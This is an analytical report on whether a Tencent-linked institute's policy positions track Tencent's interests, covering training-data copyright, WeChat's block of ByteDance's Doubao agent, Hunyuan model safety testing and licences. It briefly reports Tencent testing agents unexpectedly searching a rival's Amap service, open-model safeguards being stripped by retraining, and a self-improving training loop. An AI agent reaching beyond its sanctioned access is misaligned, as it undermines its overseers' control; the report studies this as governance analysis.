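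Cao Xinming and Fan Ye (2024) favour a fair-use exception for training data, which would let developers use protected works without permission or payment. They argue that training involves too many works for ordinary licensing to be practical, and that a compulsory licence with set fees would cost too much to run. They would put the exception in the regulations that implement the Copyright Law, with limits to protect rights holders.

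Cao Xinming and Fan work at a university where Si is an industry professor, according to CUHK LAW. This makes them an imperfect example of opinion from outside Tencent's circle, though it isn't evidence that Si influenced them. Si, who heads the institute, is also on the standing council of the Copyright Society of China.

The institute's own position on either question is unconfirmed, so copyright can't show whether the institute follows Tencent's interests. The closest statement is Si's 2024 request that the state give leading model companies priority in data. That would certainly help Tencent, but it leaves open whether developers should pay authors.

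### AI agents and WeChat

Tencent's commercial interest is easier to see in the dispute over AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks in other apps. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a prototype phone from ZTE. Two days later WeChat blocked it over security concerns, and ByteDance disabled the assistant's control of WeChat, according to Caixin Global (2026). Tencent raised a similar objection in 2017, when it accused Huawei of invading users' privacy with a feature that analysed WeChat data to recommend restaurants. Pony Ma has called assistants that record the user's screen "extremely unsafe and irresponsible".

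Security is a real concern here, because an assistant that can read the screen and press buttons might see private messages or take actions that the user did not approve. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that some banking apps also restricted Doubao. On 1 December a Chinese standards committee had issued guidelines that bar agents from imitating a user to get around an app's verification. It is unclear whether Tencent helped write them. Sacks (2026), in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy*, also treats the episode as part of a serious debate about privacy and data security.

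But the block also protected Tencent's business. Zhou Jingping of the security firm Knownsec told Yicai Global that the contest was essentially about access to private data. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, was surprised that ZTE had granted the assistant system-level permissions without the app developers' consent. He warned that agents would threaten apps' advertising income because people would spend less time in the apps. He suggested that developers might charge agents for access or share revenue with them.

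By June 2026 WeChat was giving phone assistants limited access. KrASIA's *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms* describes an arrangement with Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers. The phone's assistant communicates with WeChat through an approved connection instead of reading the screen and simulating taps. With dual authorisation, it can start calls or send messages to chosen contacts. The arrangement addresses some of the security concerns and lets Tencent decide who gets access.

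Tencent also studies the kind of screen control that WeChat refused to allow. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from the Hunyuan team, covers phone agents that combine actions on the screen with typed commands and software tools. Researchers can test an agent without releasing it into other companies' apps, so this isn't necessarily hypocritical. But it suggests that Tencent objects to who controls the agent and under what permissions, rather than to the technique itself.

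All of this concerns Tencent's conduct. There is no confirmed text in which the institute takes a side, though one may well exist, since Si's responsibilities include research on platform governance. Without such a text, the dispute is not evidence either way about whether the institute's positions follow Tencent's interests.

### Positions that would cost Tencent

The institute would clearly depart from Tencent's commercial interests if it called for mandatory outside audits of Hunyuan, payment to authors for training data, or access to WeChat for rival assistants without Tencent's approval. It is not known to have made any of these demands. The cost of the broad 2022 rules to Tencent isn't evidence of such a departure, because the institute had asked for restraint.

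Other examples of candour are milder. The 2024 safety report called for more transparent models and systematic evaluation, which would require some work from developers, but this was general advice. In the digital-human report, the institute and its partners asked whether people really need the product and whether it raises problems of ethics and likeness rights. They then wondered whether to "let the bullets fly for a while", a Chinese expression for waiting to see what happens. Waiting would suit Tencent, which sells digital humans.

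The lack of stronger examples could mean that the institute follows Tencent's interests, or that it disagrees in private. Outsiders would never see an internal memo objecting to a product.

WeChat's change of policy is a better test. If the institute defended the block in December 2025 and then praised controlled access after June 2026, that would suggest its positions follow Tencent's commercial interests. If it argued for opening WeChat to outside agents while the block was still in place, that would be a counterexample.

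## Does the institute's safety advice show in what Hunyuan does?

Some of the advice shows in Hy4, released in November 2026, but very little shows in the public documents for earlier versions. The 2024 safety and ethics report made four recommendations that outsiders can check: evaluate safety systematically, test models by attacking them, make models more transparent and work on alignment. Most of the evidence is in model cards, the pages that developers publish with a model's weights to describe its design and test results.

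| Recommendation | Hy3 preview (April 2026) | Hy4 preview (August 2026) | Hy4 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | No results in the model card | No results in the model card | Tests for cyber and biological misuse |
| Adversarial testing | None in the model card | None in the model card | Misuse tests by Tencent's own security staff |
| Transparency | Weights and capability scores | Weights, capability scores and two known faults | Weights and a system card on safety |
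| Alignment | Better instruction following | Training data from in-house experts | Offensive hacking material left out of training |

### Hy3 and the Hy4 preview

The model card for Tencent's *Hy3 preview* compares the base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, with three Chinese rivals on 20 benchmarks. These cover general knowledge, coding, mathematics and languages, but not safety. The closest to a safety test is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on which the model scored 26.47 and came third of the four. Cao Jianfeng's 2024 chapter on alignment also used factual accuracy as a measure, but this score reflects what the base model knows, and the finished assistant may behave differently. Tencent also advertises the model's excellent results in a Chinese high-school biology olympiad, but the card has no test of whether the model could help someone misuse biology.

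The full Hy3 followed in July. The vendor Interfaze reproduces Hy3's model card with a table of contents that lists sections on agents, reliability and benchmarks, but none on safety.

To evaluate *Hy4 Preview*, 163 Tencent experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model had written them. The preview averaged 2.99 out of 4, slightly ahead of two Chinese rivals, GLM-5.3 (2.92) and Kimi K3 (2.94). Tencent can clearly organise a large in-house evaluation, but the model card reports nothing similar on safety. Its section on known limitations says that the model reasons for too long and checks its own work too much, and the team adds that "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks".

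That is a reasonable way to find ordinary faults, but it is riskier for safety because Tencent can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The 2024 report advised developers to do much of the protective work before launch.

Tencent may have run safety tests on these models without publishing the results. It offered the Hy4 preview to consumers through Yuanbao, and China has rules on safety assessment for generative AI services, so Tencent presumably did some testing. But outsiders can't tell what the tests covered or how the models performed.

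### What changed with Hy4

Hunyuan's practice best matches the advice in Hy4. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent restricted the model's cybersecurity training to "defensive" content. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that summarised the Reuters story, Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into other people's systems and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points). It still trained the model to find software vulnerabilities and help fix them.

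This is a form of intervention in the training data, one of the four approaches to alignment in the 2024 report. If a model's weights are public, someone can retrain it to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse, but they also have to supply any harmful material the model never learned.

The protection is limited, though. Attackers can also use a model that finds vulnerabilities for defenders. TechNode notes that Tencent provides resources for fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data), so others could add some of what Tencent left out. It is also unclear whether the restriction applied to the Hy4 preview. Tencent had trained that model partly on data made with its security experts, and the weights had been public since August.

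InternetUA reports that Tencent's security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign of increased risk that people could use it to hack software or get around defences. They also concluded that the model could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) links the limits on cybersecurity data to both dangers, but leaving out hacking material would not obviously reduce the biological danger.

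These tests measure what the model could do for an attacker, while adversarial testing checks whether an attacker can get past its safeguards, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The launch coverage includes Tencent's conclusions on misuse, but not the scores or the level of risk that would have stopped the release.

Such details belong in the Hy4 System Card, which Tencent published with the weights. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), the card discloses the evaluation methods, the test results and the known risks. This is an improvement in transparency. Hunyuan said it was continuing a practice of publishing safety evaluations alongside its models, but that is hard to reconcile with the cards for the two previews. The practice may have started with Hy4 flash, a smaller model whose weights came out shortly before, or Tencent may have put earlier results in separate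 documents.

Tencent did all of this testing on its own model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, may offer outside evidence. It cites the technical report for Hunyuan-A13B, an older model, but a citation doesn't mean that anyone tested the model. It is unclear whether any outside body has published safety scores for Hy3 or Hy4.

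### What Tencent promises as a company

Tencent's Responsible AI Principles are too general to show much about whether Hunyuan follows the institute's advice. The five principles commit Tencent to serving humanity, managing risks such as privacy breaches and misuse, responding to hazards, explaining AI's limits to users and contributing to technical standards. The commitment to explain AI's limits is the easiest to check. The admission of two faults in the Hy4 preview meets it only in a narrow sense, while the Hy4 system card comes much closer to meeting it. Tencent published the principles in its own name, without naming an individual author.

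An industry pledge from December 2024 is more concrete. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that 17 Chinese companies endorsed safety commitments launched by the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously (including by red teaming), protect data and infrastructure, allow outside oversight and research the safety of advanced AI. A state think tank asked them to send details of their safety teams and evaluation data by 15 March 2025. The commitments are voluntary and put less emphasis on defining risk thresholds than the international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024.

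Tencent's participation is unconfirmed. Concordia AI names eight of the signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, but not Tencent.

The fullest recent account of Tencent's security work came from Zhu Dianjun, a group vice president and the company's editor-in-chief. Zhu spoke at a forum on AI safety governance in Jinan on 15 September 2026, and Zhao Guangli (2026) reported the speech in *China Science Daily*. Zhu described protections at three stages:

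- During training, Tencent isolates its computing resources to prevent leaks of training data and model files.
- When the model is running, secure hardware protects users' data and stops outsiders from stealing or altering information.
- In applications, a firewall checks what goes into and comes out of the model, and looks for attacks such as prompt injection. Other systems filter the content.

Zhu described a "sandbox" for AI agents, a closed environment that limits what an agent can do and blocks abnormal actions as they happen. Tencent also requires separate permission for each tool, records agents' actions and checks add-ons from other companies.

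Much of this resembles the 2024 report's advice on protecting code, servers and connections, but Zhao's article doesn't mention the institute. Zhu gave no failure rates, and the speech was partly a sales pitch for security products, including the firewall and a security centre for agents.

The following month, Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had behaved unexpectedly. While browsing the web, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had searched for information in Amap, a service owned by Alibaba. InternetUA reports that Tencent said its Hunyuan models were not responsible and that an internal review found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent promised to control agents' internet access more tightly and monitor them more closely. The incident suggests that the company had not applied controls like those Zhu described everywhere, though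 it doesn't show that Zhu's system failed, since Tencent may not have used it for these tests.

### Tencent's part in two governance documents

Two people from Tencent, Wang Mengyin and Wang Rong, contributed to a 2025 report on global AI governance from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. The report proposes a system centred on the United Nations. It lists them among its "experts and contributors", a group that includes people who only supplied comments. The separate writing group has no one from Tencent. The report gives their affiliation only as "Tencent", so it is unclear whether either of them worked at the institute.

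Less is known about Tencent's role in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, prepared the framework under the guidance of the CAC. The preface credits research institutes and companies without naming them. Neither Tencent's participation nor the institute's is confirmed, though Tencent's would be unsurprising because it sells both AI and security products.

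The framework is still useful for judging Hunyuan. It warns that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers can't repair every copy. Both warnings apply directly to Hy4. The framework also urges vigilance about models that improve themselves. Weeks earlier, in an announcement that mentions no safety tests, Tencent had advertised that the Hy4 preview helped develop itself. The model proposed changes to training methods and data, ran experiments and used the results in further rounds, which Tencent called "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop".

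### What the licences show

Hunyuan's licences became more restrictive and then much less so. The May 2024 licence for HunyuanDiT, an image model, granted worldwide rights. Tencent required users to follow an acceptable use policy and set additional terms for companies with more than 100 million monthly users.

Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, dated 3 December 2024, does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Arunderan quotes it in *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for users of image and video models. Tencent used the same exclusion for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 in January 2025 (Tencent, 2025) and for Hunyuan Image 3.0 that September (Tencent, 2025). Arunderan, who lives in the EU, had no idea whether it was legal to publish videos made with HunyuanVideo. The exclusion therefore didn't necessarily stop people in Europe from using the model, but it left them without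 clear permission to do so.

Tencent dropped this approach for its main language models in 2026. It released the Hy3 preview under its own licence, but the full Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use and modification. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the change removed geographical restrictions that had hindered adoption, and that open-model developers welcomed it. Tencent also used Apache 2.0 for the Hy4 preview and Hy4.

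Regulation is a plausible reason for the exclusions. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, between the worldwide licence and the first known exclusion. But Tencent gave no reason in the exclusion clause, and the UK had no comparable law. Tencent may have been worried about privacy or copyright claims instead. The later change doesn't show that Tencent had solved a regulatory problem, since the AI Act was still in force when Hy3 came out. A desire for more users explains that change at least as well.

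The new licence also has a drawback for safety. Apache 2.0 has no acceptable use policy, so Tencent gave up a contractual ban on harmful uses. Such bans are hard to enforce once someone has downloaded a model, and criminals would ignore them, but they can influence companies that care about their contracts. Without a ban, what Tencent does before release matters more. There is no public evidence that the institute advised on any of these licences.

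### Why the advice and the practice overlap

Legal duties could account for some of the agreement between the institute's advice and Hunyuan's practice. Chinese rules require providers to assess certain services and label generated content, whatever the institute recommends. Customer demand is another likely cause, because a bank or hospital that buys an AI agent will want to know who can give it instructions and what it can access. Tencent sells products that address those concerns.

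The security teams' own work probably explains much of the rest. Zhuque Lab and Hunyuan co-wrote the 2024 report, and its technical advice may have described what their engineers were already doing. In that case, the engineers influenced the institute.

Tencent, like other leading Chinese developers, more likely limited Hy4's hacking abilities in response to several hacking incidents, or to pressure from regulators, than because of the institute's advice. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *South China Morning Post* story, reports that Moonshot AI made a similar change to its best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had no reason to follow Tencent's think tank.

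Of Hunyuan's practices, its tests for cyber and biological misuse are the most likely to reflect the institute's influence. In 2024 Cao described such tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not at Hunyuan. Two years later Hunyuan had them too. But by then Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, was running the team, and Yao probably knew how OpenAI tests its models without the institute's help.
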